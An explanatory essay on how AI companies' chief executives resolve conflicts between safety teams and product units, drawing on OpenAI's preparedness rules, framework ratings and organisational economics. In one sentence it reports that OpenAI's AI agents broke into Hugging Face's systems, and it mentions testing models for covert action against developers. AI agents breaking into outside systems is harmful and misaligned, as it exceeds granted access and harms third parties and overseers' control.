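# How AI developers' leaders settle disputes between safety teams and product units

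## Who decides when safety staff and product units disagree

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, employ some people to make models more powerful, others to sell them, and others to work out what harm they could do. When a safety test takes longer than the launch schedule allows, or a safeguard uses chips that would otherwise serve paying customers, someone more senior has to decide what to do, usually the chief executive.

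A chief executive who orders a delay needs researchers and product managers to carry it out and directors and investors to tolerate it. Companies differ considerably in who their directors and investors are and in what those people can do to a chief executive they disagree with.

### The parties and their disputes

A safety team works to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do. Some of its staff work on alignment, which means trying to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Others work on preparedness, which means testing models for dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological weapons, or on policy, the rules about what a model may do for its users. A research unit trains new models and makes them more capable. A product unit builds, launches and sells services based on those models.

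The chief executive has authority over both safety staff and product units, and answers to a board of directors. Investors fund the company, and its legal form determines whether they also have a say in who sits on the board.

A safety limit is a decision to stop, delay or restrict training, testing, internal use or release on safety grounds. An override occurs when a higher level of the organization proceeds with a decision despite a lower level's stated objection. Product units can be overridden too, as when a chief executive delays a launch over their protests.

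Most of the disputes concern computing power, testing time, product features, training runs or releases. Computing power is scarce because training, customer traffic, safety experiments and safeguards all need the same chips. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. (In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.) Anyone who asks for monitoring on that scale is in effect asking the research and product units to give up capacity.

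As companies release models more often, they have less time to test each finished model before launch. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The company's response was to run automated tests on every model the framework covers and to use "deep dives", which may involve human experts, only occasionally. Safety staff and product units can therefore disagree over whether a particular model needs a deep dive.

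Formal safety frameworks mostly don't cover disputes over product features. OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot feature that misleads or upsets users falls far short of that. A new feature enters the formal procedure only if it makes a model's existing risk reports inapplicable. Otherwise, the safety team has to object through ordinary management channels, with less written policy to cite.

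The question of who decides arises earlier in training runs, before there is anything to sell. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Under such a rule, the research unit would have to wait for the documentation before continuing a run.

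A release can also be internal. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first. OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from research to use by employees and then to use by outsiders, with a safety review before each move. Safety teams and product units can therefore disagree more than once about releasing the same model, and the public may hear about only the last dispute.

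### One release, step by step

Suppose a company has finished training a model and its product unit wants to launch it next month. This example uses the rules OpenAI published in April 2025, which are more explicit than most. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for American and European regulators, still refers readers to those rules for the details of how the company decides on deployment. Constantin reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the rules, so the details may change.

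OpenAI's safety team first runs the evaluations and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report, which helps determine whether the model has crossed a threshold. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases the model. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat, and the company needs safeguards even to continue developing the model. Test scores alone do not settle the finding, because OpenAI asks for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The testers can object at this point by reporting what they found, but they cannot block the release. Any other employee can ask for a summary of the results, except for highly sensitive information, and can raise a concern about a possible breach of the rules. The company commits to tracking and investigating these concerns,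 but the rules do not stop the launch in the meantime.

The report goes to a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company, along with a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can advise the company to release the model, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. The rules also let the leadership decide without the group and explicitly deny it the power to "filibuster". If the group keeps recommending delay, the leadership can therefore overrule it, and its members can be replaced when their terms end.

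OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision at this stage and is the first person in the chain who can stop the release. The chief executive can also order it against the safety group's recommendation and accept the remaining risk. A High-capability model must have sufficient safeguards, but this requirement is less strict than it looks because the chief executive, who may want the launch, judges whether they suffice. The product unit may also benefit if a competitor has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that the company says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the competitor.

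The board is the last level of review. Its safety committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision, so the directors can also stop a release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body. However, the rules do not require the board's approval before a launch, and the directors depend on someone telling them there is a reason to intervene. If they learn of a dispute after the launch, they have to withdraw a product that customers are already using, which is much harder to order.

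Investors have no role in this procedure. If they influence a release, they do it through the board, the chief executive or the next round of funding.

Other companies use different titles, but people of similar seniority make the decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which examined how far developers have delegated their research work to AI agents, found that chief executives, chief scientists, board safety committees and Responsible Scaling Officers still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Responsible Scaling Officer is Anthropic's title for the executive in charge of its safety framework.

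### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Since so much ends up with one person, it matters who can remove that person. The companies in question have four forms of ownership.

- **Control by a nonprofit.** A nonprofit organisation appoints the directors of the company that does the business, and investors hold a stake without controlling the board. The nonprofit's directors can dismiss the chief executive, either themselves or by replacing the company's directors. OpenAI has this form.
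- **Control by one founder through dual-class shares.** The company issues two kinds of share with unequal votes, and the founder holds enough of the high-vote kind to win any vote with a minority of the capital. The board can dismiss the chief executive on paper, but the founder elects the board, so a founder who is also chief executive can lose the job only by consent. Meta is the standard example.
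- **A subsidiary of a listed company.** A parent whose shares trade on a stock exchange owns the AI developer. The parent's chief executive and board can dismiss the subsidiary's head. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, is in this position.
- **A public benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors.** The corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and a trust with no financial stake elects some of those directors. The board can dismiss the chief executive; the trust can bring this about only by electing directors who will do it. Anthropic has this form.

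The forms can overlap. A nonprofit can control a public benefit corporation, and a founder can control the listed parent of a subsidiary. In such cases the question is who, if anyone, can replace the people at the top of the chain.

### How the written rules score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these arrangements. It rated the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where developers promised to do so. The raters, from the organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent (the company does not mention the matter) to 100 per cent (exemplary), and scored phrases like "we may consider" lower than firm commitments.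 One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped one of the twelve, the Emirati company G42, to write its framework.

Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Governance made up a quarter of the total. It covered decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. These are the governance results that bear most directly on who prevails in a dispute, in per cent:

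| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure for go/no-go decisions | 75 | 75 | 50 or more | 75 | 10 |
| Executive risk officer | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Function that challenges management | 25 | 50 | 10 or less | 25 | 10 or less |
| Internal audit | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| External audit | 75 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Board risk committee | 25 | 90 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less |
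| All governance criteria | 49 | 35 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

Most companies write down how they decide. Ten of the twelve scored 50 or more on the procedure for go/no-go decisions. Far fewer provide for anyone to check the person deciding. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored 10 or less on a board risk committee. OpenAI scored 90 for having an advisory committee but only 50 for challenge to management, because its leaders can decide without that committee. It scored 90 for its board because the directors have a written right to reverse a decision. Anthropic scored 75 for external audit, but the outside reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

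A company that matched the best of the twelve on each governance criterion would score 75 on governance, while the median was 20. This gap was the widest in any part of the rating. Low scores were to be expected from a young industry measured against nuclear power, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem is adopting existing practices, because banks and nuclear operators developed risk committees and auditing long ago.

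These scores reflect only written rules. A company would score well if it had excellent rules that nobody followed, and badly if its leaders deferred to the safety team out of habit without writing anything down. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. Google DeepMind lost marks because its framework, which had named three internal councils, later mentioned only an "appropriate governance function", though the councils may be meeting exactly as before. The raters also checked whether a procedure existed but could not tell whether it was any good. The rules also change, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version the raters had scored.

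California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation, and a rule that leaves the final judgment to the chief executive is hard to violate.

### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders rely mainly on former employees, leaks to journalists, court records and the companies' own statements to learn what leaders actually do. Someone who resigned over a decision has reason to remember it as a bad one, and didn't see what happened afterwards. A company has reason to describe its safety work as intact. Court records can reveal internal documents, but the parties choose which ones to submit.

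These sources can conflict even on simple facts. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recorded in an update a day later that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Why a chief executive overruled a safety team ought to be harder to establish than whether the team exists. California sued OpenAI in November. In the week of the filing, the state's attorney general accused the company of having an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

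Disputes settled quietly leave almost no trace. Nobody resigns or calls a reporter when a product manager agrees to delay a launch by a week, or when a safety researcher drops an objection because it looks hopeless. Known cases therefore lean heavily towards open conflict, and counting them would not show how often safety teams win. It is hard to say which side this makes look more successful, since the record omits both easy victories and early surrenders. The known cases are better evidence of how an override works once a dispute has become open conflict.

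Decisions about internal use are even harder to see. Stix and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, which judged that "very little is publicly known" about them. On a related matter, Pistillo and colleagues found that companies' disclosures of how much research work they give to AI agents are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own metrics.

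Outside assessors may provide some information about how these disputes are settled. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research, which will test whether models could covertly work against their developers. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The assessors are examining the models and the safeguards around them, so even a full report might reveal little about who overruled whom.

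## How leaders overrule opponents inside an organisation

Economists and management scholars have studied for decades how chief executives overrule their own staff. Little of this research concerns technology companies, but most of it applies to any organisation where one person has the right to decide and others have to do the work.

### The company as a coalition

In *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962), the organisation theorist James March argued that a company has no single goal because it is a collection of groups that want different things and stay together as long as each gets enough out of the arrangement. He and Richard Cyert expanded the idea a year later in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, credits these two works with founding the political view of organisations. He quotes March's description of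 the executive as "a political broker", who cannot end conflicts simply by paying people and getting them to agree on some higher goal. An AI company's safety team and product unit will still want the same chips, even though both may sincerely want AI to be safe and useful.

Cyert and March thought that leaders usually build coalitions by committing the organisation to a policy that a group wants. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The head of an AI company might promise safety researchers a share of computing power, or promise a product unit a launch date. Such promises are hard to enforce because contracts often cannot cover decisions inside an organisation. If the company later uses the computing power for something else, the researchers can complain but probably cannot sue.

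Cyert and March also observed that companies leave many conflicts unresolved and attend to their goals one at a time. A manufacturer may keep production steady this quarter and rush out special orders next quarter, without working out how to do both. An AI company can likewise launch quickly in spring and give the safety team time to catch up in summer. This works less well for a single release, because the company must either keep the planned date or delay.

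Spare resources, which Cyert and March called slack, make conflicts easier to live with. Their book, as quoted by the management scholar Suzuki, defines slack as the gap between the resources an organisation has and the payments it must make to keep its coalition together. With enough spare chips, a chief executive can approve both the safety experiment and the product launch. But slack also protects units from the chief executive. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes it as reserves, sometimes hidden, that let people escape management's constraints. A research unit with unreported spare capacity can keep an experiment running after its budget has shrunk.

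The balance of power within a coalition also shifts as business conditions change. According to *Small changes on power dynamics can have a big impact*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, units in more profitable markets slowly gain power until they can form a new dominant group and redirect the company. From outside, this looks like a sudden change of strategy. A product unit that has begun to bring in most of the revenue may therefore win a dispute it would have lost two years earlier, even though the written rules haven't changed.

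### Formal and real authority

A chief executive can have the right to decide and still end up approving whatever a unit proposes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why with a mathematical model. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project from a list, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and some are harmful enough that neither person would choose a project without investigating. The superior has probability E of learning what every project would bring, and the subordinate has probability e. Each chooses how hard to investigate, and extra effort becomes steadily more burdensome.

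A superior with formal authority who has learned the facts picks her own favourite option, whatever her subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate has learned them, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. She knows he may have chosen it because it helps his career or saves him work, but on average it still brings her a fraction α of what her own favourite would, which is better than nothing. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she learns the facts and e is the probability that he does.

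If the superior knows the facts in 30 per cent of cases (E = 0.3) and the subordinate knows them in 80 per cent (e = 0.8), she decides whenever she knows them. He decides when only he knows them, which is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases, although he has no formal authority. In the other 14 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. Her right to overrule him matters only when both know the facts, which is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of cases. If they would choose the same project in half of those, she overrules him in 12 per cent of all cases.

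A leader who depends on a unit for information can find it hard to overrule that unit. Aghion and Tirole show that overload makes this harder, because a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. A chief executive who is also raising money, hiring and meeting regulators has little time to study a particular training run.

A leader could investigate more, but this would discourage her subordinate from doing so. His effort changes the outcome only when she doesn't know the facts, so his reward for extra work is proportional to the chance that she doesn't know them. Suppose she doubles her chance of learning the facts from 30 to 60 per cent, and his effort falls in proportion to the reward. His chance of learning them then drops from 80 to about 46 per cent, and the share of cases in which neither knows enough rises from 14 to 22 per cent.

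Whether the leader still benefits depends on α, which measures how closely the unit's aims match hers. Her expected benefit, before subtracting her own effort, is E + (1 − E)eα, as a share of her favourite project's value. Doubling E raises this from 0.58 to 0.69 when α = 0.5, but lowers it from 0.80 to 0.76 when α = 0.9. In this example, close supervision helps her when the unit's aims are far from her own and leaves her worse off when the two nearly agree.

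A unit that expects to lose a dispute also has a reason to withhold information. Suppose, in the model, that a subordinate has early information that would help his superior investigate. If she learns the facts, she chooses her preferred option, and he gets a fraction β of the benefit he would have had from his own. If she doesn't, he gets his own preferred option with probability e. He gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8, her choice must leave him more than 80 per cent of the benefit. A research unit that expects a safety limit to cancel its training run has a similar reason to delay reporting behaviour that would trigger the limit.

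A safety team is useful to a chief executive apart from its recommendations, because it runs its own tests and so lets the chief executive learn about a model from people who didn't build it. A chief executive who cuts the team may win the immediate argument but know less the next time the research unit proposes something.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate proposes projects, and a superior who knows too little approves them. A safety team is in a weaker position because it mostly objects to projects that others have proposed. If the company launches by default, a superior's lack of knowledge favours the launch. The model also has only one informant for each decision, whereas a chief executive hears from both the safety team and the product unit, and either can correct or confuse what the other reports.

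Leaders can limit the damage to initiative by rarely overruling people. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only in matters important to her, so that people keep working on the rest. She can also let a unit go ahead without approval and reserve the right to stop it later. Because stopping it would also cause some loss, she will intervene only if she expects to lose more by letting it continue. OpenAI's board has roughly this kind of authority over releases, which it can reverse but does not have to approve.

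### Getting the order carried out

Aghion and Tirole assume that subordinates carry out whatever their superior decides. Gibbons complains that most of organisational economics shares this assumption. He contrasts it with the view of Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote in 1938 that good executives don't issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. Leaders may have all the information they need and still lack enforcement capability, the ability to get a decision carried out against resistance.

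*Choosing Strategies for Change* (Kotter and Schlesinger, 1979) describes six methods for dealing with resistance. Its advice draws on analyses of dozens of successful and unsuccessful changes, with short accounts of a few unnamed companies as examples. The article doesn't report how often each method worked, so it is more useful for learning what managers try than for judging what succeeds.

Explanation is the mildest method. It works when people object because they lack information, provided they trust the person giving it, but it takes a lot of time. One division manager gave the same one-hour presentation about a reorganisation at least a dozen times over four months. Skipping the explanation can also do harm. The president of a bank learned from a staff analysis that the bank could lose up to $10 million on a group of property loans, and within a week he had planned a reorganisation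 of the section that managed them. To protect the share price, he showed the analysis to nobody in the section except its new manager. Three good people quit, and the upheaval crippled a loss-reduction programme he hadn't known existed.

Participation means asking potential opponents to help design the change and using their advice. The head of a small financial company gave eight managers six months to recommend changes to employee benefits, accepted most of their proposals and had them help introduce the result. Kotter and Schlesinger cite research showing that participation tends to produce commitment, while an order produces only compliance. But participation is slow, and the participants may design something bad. An AI company could let a product unit help design a safeguard that will delay the unit's launch. The unit might then build the safeguard willingly, but it might also design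 a weak one.

Training, time off and emotional support can help people who fear they won't cope with a change, though this costs money and can fail. That fear probably explains few disputes over AI releases, because a product manager who opposes a delay usually stands to lose something from it.

Kotter and Schlesinger recommend negotiation when someone will clearly lose and has considerable power to resist. In their example, a division manager whose plans would inconvenience other divisions signed an agreement with the head of each, specifying what the head would get, when, and how they would cooperate. When the heads later complained, he could point to the agreements. The drawback is that other people learn they can hold out for concessions. A chief executive who gives the product unit extra chips for accepting one delay can expect it to ask for more at the next.

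Leaders co-opt opponents by giving one of them, or someone they respect, a visible role in order to win an endorsement. For example, a division manager invited a vice president close to the company's president to help diagnose the division's problems. The vice president was too busy to do much of the analysis, but he attended the important meetings and felt committed to the conclusions. The president had disliked some of the proposals but didn't block them after talking to the vice president. Co-optation takes little effort, but people who feel tricked may resist harder than before, and the person given the role may use it for other ends. Giving the safety team's head a seat on a launch committee could be participation or co-optation, depending on whether anyone on the committee wants the advice.

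The remaining method is coercion, in which managers threaten people with dismissal, transfer or lost promotions, or actually dismiss or transfer them. It is quick and can overcome any kind of resistance, but it causes strong resentment.

Kotter and Schlesinger place these methods on a scale from fast to slow. At the fast end, a leader with a clear plan involves few people and presents them with a finished decision. At the slow end, the leader involves many people and lets the plan develop. Strong resistance, weak leaders and a need for other people's information favour going slowly, while a threat to the organisation's performance or survival favours speed. They advise leaders to go as slowly as circumstances allow.

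Leaders of AI companies often have little choice in how they deal with opponents. A safety problem discovered a week before launch is urgent, and the researchers who would have to fix it know more about the model than the executive does. Kotter and Schlesinger acknowledge that a leader who lacks power and has to act quickly can only try to gain power or accept a compromise.

Resistance can also succeed. One company president proposed a new vice president for product planning, who would have taken over most decisions about new products from the heads of marketing, engineering and production. Over two months, each of them gave six or seven reasons why the idea might not work, and the president shelved it. Another president dropped a plan for flexible working hours after a rumour spread that staff would have to work evenings and weekends on demand. Kotter and Schlesinger point out that resistance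 is good for the organisation when the resisters' analysis is more accurate than the leader's. This applies both to a safety team that objects to a launch and to a product unit that objects to a poorly designed safeguard.

### Reorganisation, budgets, deadlines and dismissal

A leader can also prevail without answering an objection, by changing the conditions under which people make it.

Leaders can overrule opponents by changing who reports to whom. If a chief executive moves a safety team's members into several product units, every researcher may keep their job, but nobody senior now represents them as a group, and each has a new manager who wants to launch a product. The three vice presidents had two months to organise because their president announced his idea before carrying it out. A leader who announces a reorganisation only after completing it gives opponents no time to organise.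 Reorganisation can also strengthen a safety team, for instance by making its head report directly to the chief executive.

Budget control is a less conspicuous way to overrule opponents. A chief executive can approve a safety project but give it too few chips to finish, which leaves the team with no refusal to appeal. A team with its own spare computing power can continue for a while, but one that must request it for every experiment will stop almost immediately. The chief executive can also withhold chips from a research unit that wants to start a training run before the safety team has finished its work.

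Deadlines affect how much a superior checks a proposal. Aghion and Tirole model a superior who does this before a product goes on sale, knowing that a better product will replace it on a fixed date. The less time the product will have on the market, the less time she spends checking, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't check at all. Each extra week on the market adds less than a week of checking. A fixed launch date therefore helps whoever wants approval. They note that a subordinate whose project the superior wouldn't choose may gain by submitting it late, although lateness could make her suspicious. A product unit that sends a model for testing just before the announced launch may get a similar advantage.

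Written procedures can protect a decision-maker from endless lobbying. Gibbons describes the economist Michael Powell's argument that concentrating control in one person gives everyone else a stronger reason to try to influence that person. Organisations may therefore restrict the flow of information, or the decision-maker's freedom to respond to it. OpenAI's rule against its safety group "filibustering" a decision can be partly understood as such a restriction, though it also weakens the people most likely to want a delay.

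A leader can dismiss an opponent. The organisation then loses what that person knew, and colleagues see that they too could lose their jobs for objecting. The threat of dismissal is credible only if the leader can manage without the person. A chief executive may find it easy to replace a policy adviser but nearly impossible to replace the group that trains the company's main model, so that group has more leverage in any conflict.

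### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by objecting, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people delay exit and try voice for longer.

Leaders find an objection harder to ignore when they believe the people raising it might leave. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, and those who remain object less. If leaders overrule a safety team and its strictest members resign, the team may be easier to overrule next time.

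How much a leader loses when staff resign depends on who leaves. If several researchers who train models go to a competitor, the company loses capability and the competitor gains it. Losing the same number of safety researchers may make the next launch easier in the short run, and hurts the company mainly if regulators, customers, future recruits or remaining colleagues care about it. This is one reason safety researchers who resign sometimes publish their reasons.

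Hirschman also described how people who stay can lose influence. In Lyndon Johnson's administration, officials who doubted the Vietnam War could become recognised dissenters. Colleagues listened politely but discounted their objections because they could predict them. Something similar can happen to a safety researcher who objects to every release. The researcher keeps a place in the meeting and a clear conscience, but the others come to treat the objection as routine.

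In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, neither the superior nor the subordinate needs to quit, because both gain something from every decision. They note that quitting becomes relevant if the superior's choice can impose a substantial loss on the subordinate. A researcher who believes a release could get people killed may well regard it as such a loss. Subordinates can also stay but stop raising objections. Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to measure subordinates' real authority is to count how often superiors overrule them, but they add that the count needs correcting because subordinates may not make proposals they know will fail. If a safety team has no recorded defeats, that may be because it persuaded everyone or because it stopped objecting.

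### Risk managers at banks

Banks provide some numerical evidence on whether the standing of cautious staff matters. A bank's risk managers are in a position rather like a safety team's, because they limit loans and trades that would earn money for other departments.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) organised their risk management. They used it to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was, then compared the index with what happened to the companies.

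Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a high score for risk controls in 2006, before the financial crisis, held fewer privately issued mortgage securities and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. Higher scores also went with lower company-wide risk from 2000 to 2008. The 2013 *Journal of Finance* version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extended the period to 1995–2010. A higher score in an earlier period was followed by lower tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) and a higher return on assets, so banks with stronger controls were not giving up profit on average.

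The study gives some evidence that strong risk functions reduce risk. The scores came before the outcomes. The 2010 analysis controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives. It also allowed for lasting differences between banks, so some banks' long-standing caution could not alone explain the result. Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to account for the possibility that past risk affects how a bank organises its controls.

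But if a board becomes more cautious, it may promote the risk officer and cut risky lending in the same few years, and the index will then partly reflect that caution. A regulator who forced a careless bank to strengthen its risk function might see much less benefit. *Risk governance*, a later study of American bank holding companies, examined practices that banks adopted after regulators intervened. It found a strong association between a board's practices for deciding how much risk to accept and both performance and tail risk. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the practices caused the results.

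Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength and independence of banks' risk functions, which varied even though every bank managed risk somehow. A similar index for AI developers would record whether the head of safety is a senior executive, whom that person reports to, and whether product managers can affect that person's pay.

It is much harder to infer from banks how large any benefit would be at an AI developer. Banks have long records of which loans went bad, so a risk manager can attach a probability and a sum of money to an objection. AI safety teams have a few years of test results for models that keep changing, so a chief executive can more easily dismiss their worries as speculation. A bank's shareholders also bear many of the losses when borrowers default, and they can see afterwards which banks avoided such losses. A developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may lose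 far less than the hospital does, so its investors have less reason to support the executive who wanted to withhold the model.

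## Political settlements: when a ruling group can enforce its decisions

A bank can give its risk officer a senior title, but its traders may still work around the limits. Governments have similar trouble with laws. Khan (2010), in *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions*, argues that whether a rule takes hold depends largely on who loses from it and how long they can resist. Mushtaq Khan, an economist at SOAS, University of London, considers this the main cause of the problem, whereas economists who study poor countries usually blame weak government agencies or unhelpful cultural norms. He develops the argument through histories of Thailand, Bangladesh, Tanzania and two Indian states, Maharashtra and West Bengal.

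### The ability to hold out

Khan defines a political settlement as a sustainable combination of power and institutions that are compatible with each other. By institutions he means rules, whether written, such as property rights, or unwritten, such as whom a shopkeeper has to pay for protection. Rules fit the distribution of power when strong groups receive benefits roughly in line with their strength. A strong group that receives much less will try to change the rules. The combination also has to keep the economy running and keep conflict below the level the society can tolerate, which varies considerably between countries.

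Khan takes his idea of power from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The driver who can hold out longer gets the outcome they want. Khan calls this ability holding power. It consists of how much a group can make others suffer in a conflict and how much it can suffer itself without giving in.

Money helps a group hold out in a conflict, but not always. A rich group can pay for a longer fight, but it may have other commitments that mean it can't afford one, while a poor group may be used to hardship. A group's holding power also depends on how well it is organised, how many people it can mobilise and whether others see its cause as legitimate.

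People fight because it is often hard to know in advance who would win. If everyone knew, the weaker side would usually concede. Conflict breaks out when a group believes it has become stronger without receiving benefits to match, and the others disagree. The fight then shows who was right. By this reasoning, the disputes at AI companies that become public are disproportionately those in which at least one side misjudged the other.

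### Why the same rule works in one place and fails in another

Khan uses the example of an overfished lake. If nobody limits the catch, the fish will run out. One solution is to give the lake to a single owner, who has a reason to preserve the stock. Another is to give it to the fishermen collectively and let them set limits. Economists who look only at decision-making may prefer the single owner, because a collective has to hold meetings and watch its members for cheating.

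Suppose, however, that the fishermen are about equally powerful. A single owner would take most of the gain, and the others would keep fishing at night, go to court or bribe the local police. Collective ownership is slower, but more people benefit from it and fewer resist, so it may take less effort overall. If one fisherman is much more powerful than the rest, individual ownership would work well, because the others would have little to gain from a fight they expected to lose. The written rule is the same in both villages. Khan claims only that one arrangement will be easier to enforce in each, not that either is just.

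When a rule goes against powerful groups, the government can end up enforcing it only partly, or insist on full enforcement and face open conflict. Partial enforcement is easy to overlook because the rule remains in force on paper. Sometimes people break the rule. In other cases the official owner shares the proceeds with whoever could have caused trouble, which makes the rule appear to work better than it does.

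Khan considers it often naive to expect the winners from a rule to compensate the losers, though the arithmetic is valid when the rule produces a net gain. The losers may not believe that the payments will continue, and the groups claiming a share may together demand more than the rule produces. A chief executive who wants to delay a launch, for example, could find that the sales staff, engineers and investors together expect more compensation than the company would gain from waiting.

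### Rivals outside and supporters below

The ruling coalition, in Khan's terms, is the set of factions that controls the government. In most of the countries he studies, these factions are networks of patrons, who distribute benefits, and clients, who support them in return. Local patrons are clients of bigger ones, so the arrangement forms a pyramid. Khan insists that tradition and deference play little part in these relationships, and that clients will readily change patrons for a better offer.

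Khan uses the term horizontal distribution of power for the strength of factions outside the coalition relative to the coalition. When these factions are strong enough to threaten the rulers' hold on office, the rulers have more reason to take what they can now and less reason to adopt policies that take ten years to show benefits. Outsiders may be weak because the coalition already includes everyone who matters, because they are poorly organised, or because the government is repressing them. Khan expects weakness that rests on repression to be the least durable.

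The vertical distribution of power is the strength of lower-level factions inside the coalition relative to its leaders. Strong lower-level factions reduce the leaders' enforcement capability because each one that an order passes through can stop it. Since leaders need nearly all of these factions to cooperate, someone who would lose from a rule can block it by winning over only a few.

Khan gives no figures for this, but an invented example shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose n units must each carry out a rule, any one of them can block it, and each does so independently with probability 0.1. The rule then survives with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.73 for three units and 0.43 for eight. To give the rule the same chance with eight units as with three, the leaders would have to reduce each unit's probability of blocking it from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

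Real units don't act independently. If the same rules annoy all of them, they will tend to block those rules together and let others pass, so more rules survive than the formula implies. If all eight always acted together, a rule's probability of survival would be 0.9. But a unit that sees another refuse without being punished may become more willing to refuse, which makes it harder for leaders to enforce their rules.

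### Four types of ruling coalition

Khan combines the two distributions into four types. Each is an extreme, and most countries fall somewhere between them.

| Ruling coalition | Excluded factions | Lower-level factions | Some of Khan's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential developmental coalition | Weak | Weak | South Korea in the 1960s |
| Vulnerable authoritarian coalition | Strong | Weak | Pakistan's military government in the 1960s |
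| Weak dominant party | Weak | Strong | India under Congress in the 1950s and 1960s; Tanzania under its ruling party, CCM, from 1992 |
| Competitive clientelism | Strong | Strong | Bangladesh and India after the 1980s; Thailand in the 1980s and 1990s |

A potential developmental coalition can plan for the long term and get its plans carried out. Khan calls it "potential" because good policy also requires leaders who want development and a country with some technical skills to build on. A secure leadership with obedient subordinates could just as easily enforce harmful policies.

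An authoritarian coalition can also enforce its decisions, at least at first, but it has strong opponents, whom it excludes by banning political activity and, if necessary, using force. The strongest coalitions of this type use the least violence. Tanzania's one-party government of the 1960s faced little opposition and restricted political organisation mainly to prevent opposition from developing. Pakistan's military rulers also started out strong, but they became more violent as opposition grew, and a mass uprising overthrew them in 1969.

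A dominant party can win contested elections because its rivals are weak or divided. Its difficulty is deciding which factions to include. If it includes every powerful faction, no outsider can challenge it, but almost any member can block its policies and each faction gets less. If it leaves some out, those factions can organise against it and tempt its members away.

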